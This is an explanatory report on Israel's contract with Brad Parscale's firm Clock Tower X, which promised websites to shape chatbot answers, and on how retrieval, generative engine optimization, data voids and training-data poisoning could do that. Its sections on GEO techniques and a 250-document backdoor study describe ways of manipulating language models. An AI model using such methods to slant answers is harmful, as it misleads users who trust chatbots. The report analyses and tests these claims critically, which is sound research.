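# Israel's contract with Brad Parscale's Clock Tower X to influence chatbot answers

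## What did Israel hire Clock Tower X to do, and how much has it paid?

Clock Tower X LLC is an American communications firm that has worked for the government of Israel since September 2025. Its owner, Brad Parscale, directed digital operations for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and managed the 2020 campaign until Trump replaced him. Israel hired the firm for a broad publicity campaign in the United States, with videos, social media posts, advertising and messages on conservative radio. The contract also included something new, a plan for the firm to put up websites meant to affect what ChatGPT and similar chatbots tell users. The press has concentrated on that plan and has often failed to distinguish between what the contract promised, what the firm published and what chatbots then repeated. The contract is the best documented part of the affair because American law required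 Parscale to make it public.

### The parties and the law

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) covers people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a "foreign principal", meaning the foreign government, party, company or person who engages them. It allows such work but requires disclosure. The official form that Clock Tower X (2026) completed in June 2026 sets out the main duties. An agent must register with the Justice Department within ten days of becoming one, and before starting work. The agent must also file a copy of every written agreement with the principal, and any later changes, and account for money received and spent. These papers are available online for anyone to read.

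FARA also requires an agent to label the "informational materials" it distributes for its principal and to file copies of them. Clock Tower X's pages therefore carry a notice that the firm distributes them "on behalf of the State of Israel". The Department of Justice's list of the firm's filings shows at least one new batch of material in every week of June and July 2026.

The money comes from Israel's Foreign Ministry, which works through the Israeli Government Advertising Agency (LAPAM, its Hebrew acronym). The agency uses Havas Media Germany GmbH, the Frankfurt arm of the French advertising group Havas. Havas pays Clock Tower X, based in Medina, Ohio, and Clock Tower X pays its own subcontractors. Parscale filed one form for the ministry and another for Havas, according to Mediaite's *Former Trump Campaign Manager Registers as Foreign Agent for Israel*. The Justice Department lists the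 two together as "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH".

Israel also hires other American firms through Havas. Responsible Statecraft counted seven Havas subcontractors that had registered as Israel's agents within a year (*Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push*). Israel has paid more than $100 million through Havas since 2018, according to the Palestinian news agency PNN, which cited a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz.

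In April 2025, Israel's Foreign Ministry signed a $600,000 deal with SKDK, a public relations firm close to the Democratic Party, which planned, among other things, to spread pro-Israel posts through automated accounts. SKDK ended the deal in September after the investigative site Sludge exposed those plans, and denied having carried out the automated work. Within days, Clock Tower X and two other young American firms registered as agents for Israel, with contracts worth at least $10 million in total, as Shaw (2025) reported in *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*. Clock Tower X's contract was the largest.

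Parscale registered on 18 September 2025, and his paperwork lists that day as the start of the work, according to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel*. Reports disagree about when the two sides made the agreement. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war ...* dates it to August, based on the FARA records, and Haaretz also gave that month. Time magazine, which also reviewed the filings, reported that Havas hired the firm in September, and YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate ...* (2026) says the agreement was signed on 8 September.

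### The first contract

The declared purpose was "a nationwide campaign in the United States to combat antisemitism". Havas would pay Clock Tower X $1.5 million a month for four months, to 31 December 2025. According to Shaw, Clock Tower X had to make at least 100 "root creative assets" (original videos, graphics, audio and texts) and 5,000 variants of them every month. At least 80% of the content had to suit Gen Z, roughly people in their teens and twenties, on platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. The firm also had to deliver 50 million paid impressions a month at an average price below $2 per thousand. An impression is one display of an ad or post, so one person can account for many.

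In *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels turning ChatGPT into ...*, the Israeli news site Ynet called the impressions target unusually high for a social media campaign. But at $2 per thousand, fifty million impressions would cost only $100,000, a fifteenth of the monthly fee. Either the firm meant to go far past the minimum, or most of the fee was for something other than bought exposure. Shaw adds that Parscale's firm promised matching funds for the campaign, an unusual offer for a contractor. The reported totals include only Israel's money.

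Under the contract, the firm would also work its "narrative messaging" into the properties of Salem Media, a conservative Christian company with a national radio network and websites such as RedState and PJ Media. Parscale is Salem's chief strategy officer, so he was promising a client access to his own employer's outlets. He also promised monthly campaigns of search engine optimization, which adjusts web pages so that search engines rank them higher. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, a summary of early press reports, identifies the intended tool as the program MarketBrewAI. The contract used "sentiment movement" among the people reached as a measure of success, according to the Washington Examiner.

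The campaign's official subject was antisemitism, but a Foreign Ministry official told Time magazine that it was also supposed to keep young American conservatives from turning against Israel. Parscale acknowledged that goal to the magazine. Ynet reported both statements in *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026). In a Pew poll of March 2026, 57% of Republicans aged 18 to 49 had an unfavourable opinion of Israel.

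### "GPT framing results"

The item in the statement of work that drew most of the attention committed Clock Tower X to the "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing ..."

GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of language model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and many people use the term loosely for any chatbot. "GPT framing" has no settled meaning in computing or advertising, and the clause doesn't define it. It presumably refers to the angle from which a chatbot presents a subject. The clause doesn't specify a chatbot, a topic, a baseline for measuring change, or a figure like the 50 million impressions, so a client couldn't use it to check whether the firm had delivered.

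The clause also does not specify how a website would reach a chatbot. It could do so through training data, the text a language model learns from before anyone uses it, or through retrieval, the chatbot's search for web pages when a user asks a question. Axios and Ynet both took the clause to be about training data, though Axios used the word "seemingly" to show that it was guessing.

Other reports claimed more than the clause supports. Truthout's *Israel Has a New $6M Plan to Flood Gen Z Platforms With ...* opened by claiming that the firm would "manage AI frameworks", and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre described the firm's alleged task as training ChatGPT. The clause commits Clock Tower X to publishing content and doesn't give it access to any company's model. When Time returned to the contract in July 2026, it listed ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as the systems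 Parscale had pledged to influence, which is a reasonable reading of "GPT" but more specific than the clause.

The intent is less in doubt, because Parscale has spoken about it. The Washington Examiner reported that he confirmed using the firm's websites, at least 11 by then, to affect search results and chatbots including ChatGPT and Claude. He called it "ethical and critical" to have accurate information in "search and AI systems", given how much they now shape public understanding.

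### The money

The filings point to three successive agreements, but Responsible Statecraft and YAC News both attribute the widely cited $46.5 million to a single contract.

| Agreement | Amount | Months covered |
|---|---|---|
| First contract, August or September 2025 | $6 million | September to December 2025 |
| Filing of 26 December 2025 | $9 million | Probably January to March 2026 |
| Agreement of 2 June 2026 | $31.5 million | April to October 2026 |

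Only the middle row is in dispute. Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, and Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran for ...* (2026) both read the December filing as an increase in the programme from $6 million to $9 million. On that reading, only $3 million was new, and the three agreements total $40.5 million. The Washington Examiner instead described a lump sum of $6 million and a further $3 million as an "advertising budget", replacing the earlier monthly payments. That seems to describe a new agreement worth $9 million, which would bring the total to $46.5 million.

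A later disclosure favours the second reading. The Intercept, in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money to His Longtime ...*, found a filing in which Clock Tower X reported receiving more than $15 million from Havas. The filing was probably the supplemental statement, a periodic account of an agent's income and spending, that the Justice Department lists under 18 May 2026. The $6 million and $9 million add up to $15 million. If $9 million had been the running total, adding one or two of the later monthly payments would give $13.5 million or $18 million, and neither fits as well.

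The third agreement, dated 2 June 2026, is the clearest. In it, Havas Media Germany set out seven payments of $4.5 million, one for each month from April to October, although April and May had already passed. Clock Tower X filed the agreement as an exhibit on 7 June. The exhibit is presented only as an update to the existing arrangement and gives no cumulative total, so the $46.5 million is an inference. The arithmetic and the reported receipts support it, but no filing found so far contains the number.

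The total is also what Israel agreed to pay. Clock Tower X had reported receiving a little over $15 million by spring 2026. The other $31.5 million comes from a payment schedule, and the schedule does not prove that Havas paid every instalment.

If the $9 million covered January to March, the monthly rate rose from $1.5 million to $3 million and then to $4.5 million. News reports have lagged behind these increases. In July 2026, when the rate was $4.5 million, the Jerusalem Post's *Fmr. Donald Trump aide linked to Israeli campaign seeking conservative backing on ...* repeated Time's figure of $1.5 million a month.

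These sums pay for the whole campaign, and no filing found so far gives a separate price for the websites or the chatbot work. Every line in the June schedule is described as "Digital Advertising", and the accompanying form describes the arrangement only as a monthly fee for services. The chatbot work may have cost a small part of the total, since publishing articles is cheap compared with buying advertisements.

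Israel's government decided to spend 545 million shekels, about $145 million, on all of its public diplomacy in 2025, through a program named Project 545 after that decision. Clock Tower X's first contract was equal to about 4% of that budget. Ynet reported in a headline that Israel was spending more than half a billion shekels on turning ChatGPT into a tool of public diplomacy, but the article itself shows that this sum is the entire Project 545 budget. The two are easy to confuse because Eran Shiovitz, whom the Clock Tower X filings list as the ministry's contact, also leads Project 545.

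Israel's spending has grown since then. The Intercept reported that its public diplomacy budget for 2026 is $730 million. The Quincy Institute expects Israel to become the biggest spender under FARA that year. The institute is a Washington think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft and favours a less interventionist foreign policy.

### Subcontractors, text messages and influencers

The Intercept found that Clock Tower X passed $13 million of the $15 million it had received to other companies, many of them run by Parscale's political allies. The largest payment, $6 million, went to SparkFire Technologies, which sells AI-written text messages. Its software sends people personalised texts, analyses their replies, and stores the results to choose what to send next. Clock Tower X used the service to contact Americans in the name of supposed peace organisations. SparkFire claims in its marketing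 that such conversations have a 45% "conversion rate". The number of people the Israeli campaign texted is unknown.

The biggest known AI expense in the campaign was for SparkFire, which sends texts to people, rather than for changing ChatGPT's answers. SparkFire's texts often linked to Clock Tower X's websites and videos, so the sites were serving human readers as well as chatbots. That makes it even harder to tell how much of the money went to the chatbot work.

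Portman Road Strategies, a firm run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, received just under $5 million for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. Fourteen of the 18 people on the Clock Tower X team worked for another of Shields's companies, Convergence Media. Close to half a million dollars went to Three Tech, a software developer with ties to Parscale's other businesses. Parscale also spent more than $500,000 of his client's money on advertising through a subsidiary of Salem Media, where he is an executive. Salem's vice-president for communications also registered as an agent for Israel, in October 2025.

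The operation also paid influencers, according to Time. In July 2026, three people familiar with the campaign told the magazine that influencers received suggested wording in private group chats and that their pay depended on how widely their posts spread. The work ran through a network of linked firms, including Parscale's Campaign Nucleus and a company called Influenceable. One participant, Eyal Yakoby, said he took money to fight antisemitism online but was never paid to promote a view he did not already hold. A different contractor, Bridges Partners, ran a separate Israeli influencer programme, Project Esther, under agreements worth up to $900,000.

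Time's report caused a stir because a senior American official claimed to have traced posts attacking the US ceasefire with Iran to Parscale. After the two countries agreed the ceasefire on 17 June 2026, the official noticed that several pro-Trump influencers were attacking it in nearly identical words. Parscale denied the claim and said he had never funded or organised any effort to undermine Trump. The official is anonymous, and the published evidence amounts to similar posts at similar times, which is consistent with a paid campaign but does not show who commissioned the posts. Israeli officials complained separately that Israel's campaign had not worked, and one said that "things have only gotten worse".

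### After October 2026

The last payment in the June schedule covers October 2026. Clock Tower X registered three more staff members on 31 July. On 3 August it filed new labelled material under the slogan "Strong allies. Safer America" (Clock Tower X, 2026). No filing or report found so far shows an extension beyond 31 October.

Israel has also hired Starboard, a Virginia marketing firm with a large database of conservative Americans, for related work. Starboard signed a $500,000 contract on 13 October for a 120-day "multichannel persuasion pilot", as Shaw (2026) reported in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'*. The intermediary was LDRS Group, an influencer marketing company in Tel Aviv, and Havas does not appear in the arrangement. Starboard's deliverables include a "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice", apparently the cost of changing one person's mind about Israel.

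There is too little evidence to conclude that Starboard has replaced Clock Tower X. Starboard's contract is worth about a ninth of what Clock Tower X was due for a single month. The lack of a published renewal is also weak evidence that Clock Tower X's work has ended. FARA requires the firm to file any new agreement, but the one covering April 2026 did not appear in the public register until 7 June, more than two months after the period it covered began. With the same delay, an agreement for November would not appear until January 2027.

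## How can a website change what a chatbot says?

Clock Tower X's contract did not specify whether its websites would reach chatbots through retrieval or through training data. Retrieval can work within days of publication and usually leaves a citation that the user can check, while training takes months and leaves no citation.

### Retrieval

If someone asks ChatGPT whether the Palestinian Authority still pays prisoners' families, the model may answer from its training alone. If it searches the web, it writes its own search terms. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues captured the data that ChatGPT's website sent back during searches between March and July 2026. They put 80 questions to GPT-5.5 Instant, one of ChatGPT's faster models, 20 times each. The model averaged 1.45 searches per answer, and none of the searches matched the user's exact wording.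 A publisher that wants ChatGPT to find its pages therefore has to anticipate the chatbot's phrasing as well as the user's.

The searches for each answer returned about 23 candidate pages, with short extracts from their text. The model then wrote an answer and cited six or seven pages, including some supporting pages that users don't see listed separately. Slower "thinking" models search much more. GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged nearly 12 searches and 74 candidate pages per answer, but cited only about eight.

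The results also vary widely between attempts. Of all the candidate pages for a question, 44.5% appeared in only one of the 20 attempts, and fewer than 8% appeared in 14 or more. Websites recurred more reliably than individual pages, which probably favours a publisher with many pages on a subject. A high Google ranking doesn't guarantee a citation either, since the first five pages of Google results contained only about 6% of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant cited. The search engine optimization in Clock Tower X's contract would not by itself have put its sites into ChatGPT's answers.

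Other chatbots use other search systems. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude relies on outside infrastructure to gather web results, so its sources can change from moment to moment. The company also said it reviews cases where low-quality sources reach users and tries to reduce them. A publisher's site can stop appearing in answers whenever a search provider or AI company changes its system.

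### Training

Developers collect training data with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. They also use existing archives, especially Common Crawl, a non-profit's huge collection of web pages. They filter out duplicates and much low-quality text, then train the model to predict the remaining text. The finished model contains billions of numerical settings rather than a library of pages. Each setting is shaped by an enormous number of documents, so it is usually impossible to trace an answer back to one website.

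The investigative news site Drop Site found that Common Crawl began archiving Clock Tower X's network in early 2026, according to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of Drop Site's report. Developers could therefore have trained on the pages, but the finding doesn't show that any did. Drop Site noted that Common Crawl supplied 80% of the tokens (words and word fragments) for OpenAI's GPT-3, but that model dates from 2020, and developers now disclose much less about their data. The network began publishing in October 2025, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned from it.

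Many headlines left out this difference. Misbar (2025), an Arab fact-checking site, wrote that Israel had hired a firm to "train ChatGPT". Drop Site called its investigation *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*. In everyday English, "training" a chatbot could mean getting it to repeat something by any method, but in AI the word refers to the developer's work on the model itself. The Israeli business paper Calcalist made the distinction correctly when it covered a separate pro-Israel campaign, explaining that publishing more sources can influence what chatbots retrieve or cite, which is different from retraining them.

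The contract fits retrieval better than training. It refers to results in "GPT conversations" and requires monthly search optimization. The first agreement ran for only four months, which is too short for new web pages to go through a developer's training process and change a released chatbot. The firm's technical partner has also described its work in terms of retrieval. Still, crawlers can copy any public page, so pages published for retrieval may also enter the training data at no extra cost to the firm.

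### Generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and arranging web content so that AI systems are more likely to find, use and cite it. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO* and ran the first large test. For each question, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and asked it for an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages, trying nine methods in turn, and measured the share of the answer that cited it, giving more weight to sentences near the top.

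An unaltered page had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised that to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, which is the source of the common claim that GEO can increase visibility "by up to 40%". Adding statistics raised the share to 25.2%, and adding references raised it to 24.6%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old trick for search engines, lowered it to 17.7%. A more authoritative tone made little difference. When the researchers added references to all five pages at once, the page Google had ranked fifth more than doubled its share, while the top page lost 30% of its share. GEO may therefore help an obscure website more than an established one, provided the chatbot finds it.

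Martinez (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* and stressed that the 40% figure applies only to pages the researchers had already given the model. Even the researchers' test on Perplexity, a commercial chatbot built around web search, used uploaded files. Martinez found good evidence that a retrieved page can change an answer, but no technique with a consistent effect, across platforms and over time, on whether chatbots find a page. Some rewrites meant to attract citations even made retrieval less likely.

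More recent data from real searches give only modest clues about what chatbots cite. Jiang and colleagues found that 16.9% of the extracts GPT-5.5 Instant cited had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9% of those it did not cite. Pages that appeared in many attempts were also more likely to be cited, while a recent publication date made no clear difference. These are correlations, so long extracts may just be more common on the kinds of site that the model cites for other reasons.

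### The websites and Market Brew's simulation

Clock Tower X gave each of its websites a separate name and subject. By March 2026 the Washington Examiner had identified eleven:

| Website | Subject |
|---|---|
| Paxpoint | Israel's efforts to make peace |
| Allyvia | Benefits of the alliance with Israel for Americans |
| FactSignal | Rebuttals of criticism of Israel, presented as fact-checks |
| Feeding You Fiction | Similar rebuttals, mostly in video |
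| Justorium | Legal arguments for Israel |
| Econora | Trade between the two countries |
| Innovascope | Israeli technology |
| Culturavia | Religious and cultural ties |
| Compassion Pulse | The human cost of war, with stories critical of Israel's enemies |
| Cognitura | How radical groups recruit |
| Truth About Iran | Criticism of Iran |

Other counts differ. Poulson had earlier listed nine brands, but one of them, Allies for Peace, was a video channel. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reported nine websites in April, and Drop Site later reported ten. The counts may differ partly because reporters included different sites in the network. A FactSignal page saved on 30 April links to eight sister sites under the heading "Friends for Peace", which makes nine with FactSignal. Feeding You Fiction and Truth About Iran are not on that list.

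Most of the sites average a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to Drop Site, which concluded that they were not intended for human readers. The low traffic fits that conclusion, but an unsuccessful website for people would also have few visitors, and the campaign's text messages did send people to these pages.

Market Brew, a search and AI modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, did the technical work. Axios reported that the team built a simulated AI platform and tested whether it picked up content from the sites. The team concluded that AI systems were most likely to use pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. This roughly agrees with the earlier GEO experiments, in which references and statistics helped but a persuasive tone didn't.

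A simulation is useful only if it behaves like the real product, and ChatGPT is hard to imitate. Jiang and colleagues tried to predict its citations using Google results and OpenAI's search tool for software developers. Combined, these contained only 26% of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant cited. Market Brew may have a better model, but Parscale's team declined to release data on its results.

Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, told Axios it was a "misconception" that anyone could persuade AI systems directly. He said a publisher can only structure and source its information so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve it. He described the work as "less about changing the conversation" than about making facts "eligible to be part of it". His account of the mechanism is sound, but it plays down the purpose. Clock Tower X had promised its client that it would affect how conversations were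 framed, and a chatbot that retrieves one side's selection of facts may well answer differently.

### A page from the network

In March 2026 Clock Tower X filed its Paxpoint article *Promised Reform, Old Practice* (2026), which is about the payments in the example above. The article argues that the Palestinian Authority promised to end payments to convicted terrorists and attackers' families but has continued them under another name. Critics call the system "Pay for Slay", a phrase the article uses in its title and several headings. A search containing the phrase would match the page more closely than a search for "prisoner payments", so the wording of the user's question could affect whether the chatbot finds the article.

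Five "key takeaways" appear below the title. Each makes sense without the rest of the article, so a chatbot could use one with little rewriting. A section of frequently asked questions further down has the heading "How has the international community responded to 'Pay for Slay' programs?" The paragraphs under it answer that question directly, which could help a search system match them to a similar query. They also mention that President Mahmoud Abbas issued a decree in February 2025 to end the old system, and that the European Commission welcomed the decree but later criticised continued payments.

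The article has six footnotes, which link to Al Jazeera, the Jerusalem Post, the Times of Israel, the text of a US law and two pages from Palestinian Media Watch, an Israeli monitoring group. In the GEO experiments, references like these raised a page's share of the answer. They may also help readers, who can follow the links. The site itself was less carefully maintained, and in the filed copy its "Terms of Use" link leads to a placeholder telephone number, 123-456-7890.

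The disclosure label is separate from the takeaways and the answers, so a search system that passes only an extract of the page to the model could leave the label out. A system that passes the whole page would include it, but the model might still not mention it to the user.

Other pages follow much the same pattern. Allyvia's *A Strategic Power Move* (2026), about a nuclear project in Israel, has a table of contents, takeaways and the label, but no footnotes. Paxpoint's *Hezbollah Disarmament Is Key To Ending the Conflict* (2026) has footnotes and links to three other Paxpoint articles in its opening paragraph. Such links help crawlers find more of a site, but they don't provide independent support because the same firm runs both pages.

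### Data voids

A chatbot is more likely to use a new website in its answer when few other sites cover the same subject. A subject with few reliable pages is called a data void, because a search on it returns whatever somebody has published. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that assesses online disinformation risks, tested how two chatbots' models handled such subjects.

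The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, a French model, about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. They examined 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, but Mistral did so in only 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about a fifth of all its answers. For Mistral, the figure was 48%, or about a third of all its answers.

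One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence of this to stating it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Retrieval is easier to trace than training, but Claude sometimes searched without citing sources, so the researchers had to work out which ones it had used from the text of its answers.

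GDI also tried blocking 191 websites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block, and for one with it. The block did not clearly change how often Claude agreed with the claims, though 34 answers were too few to detect a small change. Blocking known sites may therefore do little if the same claims are available elsewhere.

The 70% figure can't be applied to Israel's campaign, because GDI chose questions that fell into data voids and tested only two models. The war in Gaza is one of the most heavily covered subjects in the world, so on general questions about it Paxpoint competes with news agencies, UN bodies, human rights groups and Wikipedia. The network has a better chance of influencing answers to narrow questions. Shaw (2026), in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, reported that within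 days of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, the network was publishing a stream of articles about them. One presented the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights. The strikes were heavily covered, but few other publishers are likely to have made that argument.

### The data-poisoning argument

Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change how a model behaves. To show how little text this might take, Drop Site cited research in which about 250 documents were enough to give a language model a "backdoor", whatever the model's size. Clock Tower X has published hundreds of articles, but the experiment tested something very different from political persuasion.

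*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

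The researchers measured success by how much less predictable a model's text became after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although they were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. In a second experiment, the team taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that effect.

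The rest of the training data contains nothing about what should follow a trigger phrase, so adding billions of ordinary words does not contradict the poisoned documents. But a model learns about Gaza from a vast number of pages that disagree with one another, and many of them would contradict the 250 new ones. Israel's campaign would also need to change answers to ordinary questions from people who have never heard of Paxpoint, whereas the researchers wanted the model to behave normally for everyone who didn't use the trigger.

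The team also knew that its documents were in the training data, but Clock Tower X's pages would first have to get past a developer's filters. In a separate experiment, the researchers used poisoned examples in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, to make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. So backdoors can do more than produce gibberish, but this one also needed a trigger and control over the training examples.

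The study does support the narrower concern that a few hundred documents can teach a model what to associate with a phrase that hardly anyone else uses. In Clock Tower X's material, the most likely phrases of this kind are invented site names such as Econora and Justorium. A model could learn the firm's description of those sites without changing its answers about the war.

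## Have chatbots repeated the material?

At least two chatbots, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, have cited Clock Tower X's websites. No test published so far shows that the sites changed what a chatbot told its users. Press coverage often runs these claims together and sometimes adds others about training or public opinion, so it helps to separate four possible findings:

- A crawler has copied a page into an archive that developers may use for training.
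- A chatbot has cited the page.
- The chatbot's answer is different from the one it would have given without the page.
- Someone who read the answer has changed their mind.

When a chatbot cites a page, that doesn't show the page was used for training, because chatbots can cite pages that no developer has ever trained on. It also doesn't show that the page changed the answer, since several other sources may make the same point.

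### Tests of the Clock Tower X sites

In March 2026, about five months after the network began publishing, the Washington Examiner tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the network's sites and failed. The paper didn't publish its questions or say how many it had tried, so the result is hard to interpret. If a chatbot cited one of the sites in 5% of its answers to a question, a reporter who asked it ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no citation, and would need to ask about 60 times to bring that chance below 5%.

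In April, Axios ran one ChatGPT search about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of the campaign's sites. ChatGPT cited none of the sites. The borrowed wording should have made a match easier, so this result is slightly stronger evidence against the campaign's effectiveness than the same result from a neutral question would be. But ChatGPT generates its own search terms, so the borrowed wording may never have reached the search engine.

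Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were already using information from the sites, but it declined to release any data. Without that data, the claim is weak evidence, and the firm, whose contract Israel had recently renewed, had an interest in reporting good results.

The first published examples of chatbots citing the network came in July. Drop Site asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes", and its top source was Allyvia, the Clock Tower X site about how the alliance benefits Americans. Drop Site reported that Copilot also cited the network. Both chatbots found the sites through their search systems.

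The question favoured Allyvia, though, because it asked whether cooperation is beneficial, and the site is entirely about the benefits. A question about what military aid to Israel costs Americans would probably bring up other pages. Perplexity might also have answered yes without Allyvia, because American officials and think tanks have made the same case for decades. To show that the site was responsible, someone would have to ask the same question again with Allyvia removed from the search results.

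Drop Site nevertheless wrote "It's Working" in its headline. The article attributed that judgment to disinformation experts who had reviewed its analysis of chatbot queries and training data, and it warned that tens of millions of Americans were "increasingly likely" to receive manipulated answers. The headline is right if "working" means that some chatbots cite the sites. Supporting the warning would require data on how often chatbots cite them and evidence that the rate was rising. No account of the investigation found so far gives the number of questions Drop Site asked or the share of answers that cited the network.

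Citations appeared in July but not in March or April. The difference may come from the choice of chatbot rather than the date, because neither of the earlier tests included Perplexity or Copilot. Drop Site also asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint.org. Because the question names the site, the answers can show whether a chatbot mentions the sponsor, but not whether it would have used Paxpoint without being prompted to.

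### The pages in Common Crawl

Seven Clock Tower X sites appear 294 times in Common Crawl's July 2026 index, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). Common Crawl said its October archive held 2.16 billion pages. If the July archive was about as large, these sites made up roughly one page in seven million.

Drop Site called the pages "a drop in the bucket" but argued that very few documents can be enough to manipulate a chatbot. It cited a backdoor experiment that used 250 documents. The Guardian's count is higher than that, but the experiment didn't test political persuasion.

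Nick Cleveland-Stout, a research associate at the Quincy Institute, told The Guardian that he worries more about chatbots being trained on the material than about them citing it. A chatbot that repeats what it learned in training "won't even cite the sources", he said, so users have nothing to check. That is a good reason to watch the archive, but the 294 entries don't show that any model has learned from them.

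The evidence is also tentative for a much larger campaign, the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, reports that Common Crawl had archived some of this material and describes "further signs" that language models had absorbed it. Clock Tower X has published hundreds of articles, so any trace in a model would probably be harder to find.

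Neither a chatbot's citation of a site nor the site's presence in Common Crawl shows that the chatbot was trained on it. But Responsible Statecraft later wrote, in an article that Common Dreams republished, that Drop Site had found many chatbots "successfully trained" on the sites, particularly Copilot and Gemini. Researchers could get better evidence by questioning a model with its web search turned off. If it described Justorium or Econora correctly, it probably learned about them in training, though possibly from news reports about the campaign rather than from the sites.

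### What a better test would involve

The Washington Post came closer to a proper measurement in October 2026, when it tested how often chatbots cited a different website, the Ballot Brief. The site is an AI-written guide to the American midterm elections, and its owner, Ben Torres Ezrick, designed it to influence chatbots. According to the results quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026), ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from non-profits, but in the Post's second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief.

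Those figures make it plausible that a small publisher could reach many chatbot users, although local election questions probably have fewer competing sources than questions about Gaza. The change in Claude's answers also shows that a single round can establish little. Search indexes and page-ranking systems change constantly, so the Washington Examiner's result from March may not apply to Claude in July.

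The user's location also affects chatbot answers. A study covered in Ynetnews' *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* compared ChatGPT's answers on Gaza, occupation and war crimes in several countries. In Israel the chatbot emphasised security and self-defence. In the United States it gave more attention to international law and civilian casualties, and in Turkey to the regional balance of power. Reporters in London and Washington could therefore ask the same question on the same day and get different answers for reasons unrelated to Clock Tower X.

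For a convincing test, people who had never seen the sites would write several dozen neutral questions, such as "What are the costs and benefits to the United States of military cooperation with Israel?" Researchers would ask each chatbot every question at least 60 times over several weeks, keeping the location and language fixed. In half of the runs, they would block the Clock Tower X sites from the search. Reviewers who didn't know which answers came from runs with the sites blocked would score how favourable each answer was to Israel and look for claims distinctive to the sites.

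Any difference between the two sets of answers would be an estimate of the sites' effect. If the answers matched, the citations would have had no measurable effect, however often they appeared. Researchers could then study opinion by showing one set or the other to randomly chosen readers and comparing their views afterwards.

GDI ran a small version of this test by blocking Kremlin-aligned sites, but it had too few answers to detect a modest effect. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, another small study of Kremlin-linked sites, found little evidence under controlled conditions that Russia had manipulated the chatbots. It attributed the occasional citations to a shortage of credible pages on the subject. A citation is therefore not necessarily proof that a campaign succeeded.

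Outsiders can't run the full test on every product. An ordinary ChatGPT user has no reliable way to remove a website from the chatbot's searches, and OpenAI's search tool for developers returns noticeably different pages than ChatGPT does. The AI companies could easily run the test themselves. Testing the effect of including the pages in training data would be much harder, even for them, because they would have to train a model twice, with and without the pages.

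### The Hanover Institute

Similar tests in August 2026 covered a second Israeli-funded site, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. It looks like an American think tank, but The Guardian could find no legal entity of that name, no address and no named staff. Piro Inc., a New York media production company, distributes the institute's reports for Israel through Havas, the same intermediary that pays Clock Tower X.

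The site published 124 reports between 6 and 14 August, totaling more than 560,000 words. It published 73 of them on 12 and 13 August. All but one of the headlines open with a question of the kind people type into chatbots, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the reports through the AI detector GPTZero, which classified 11 as AI-written with high confidence.

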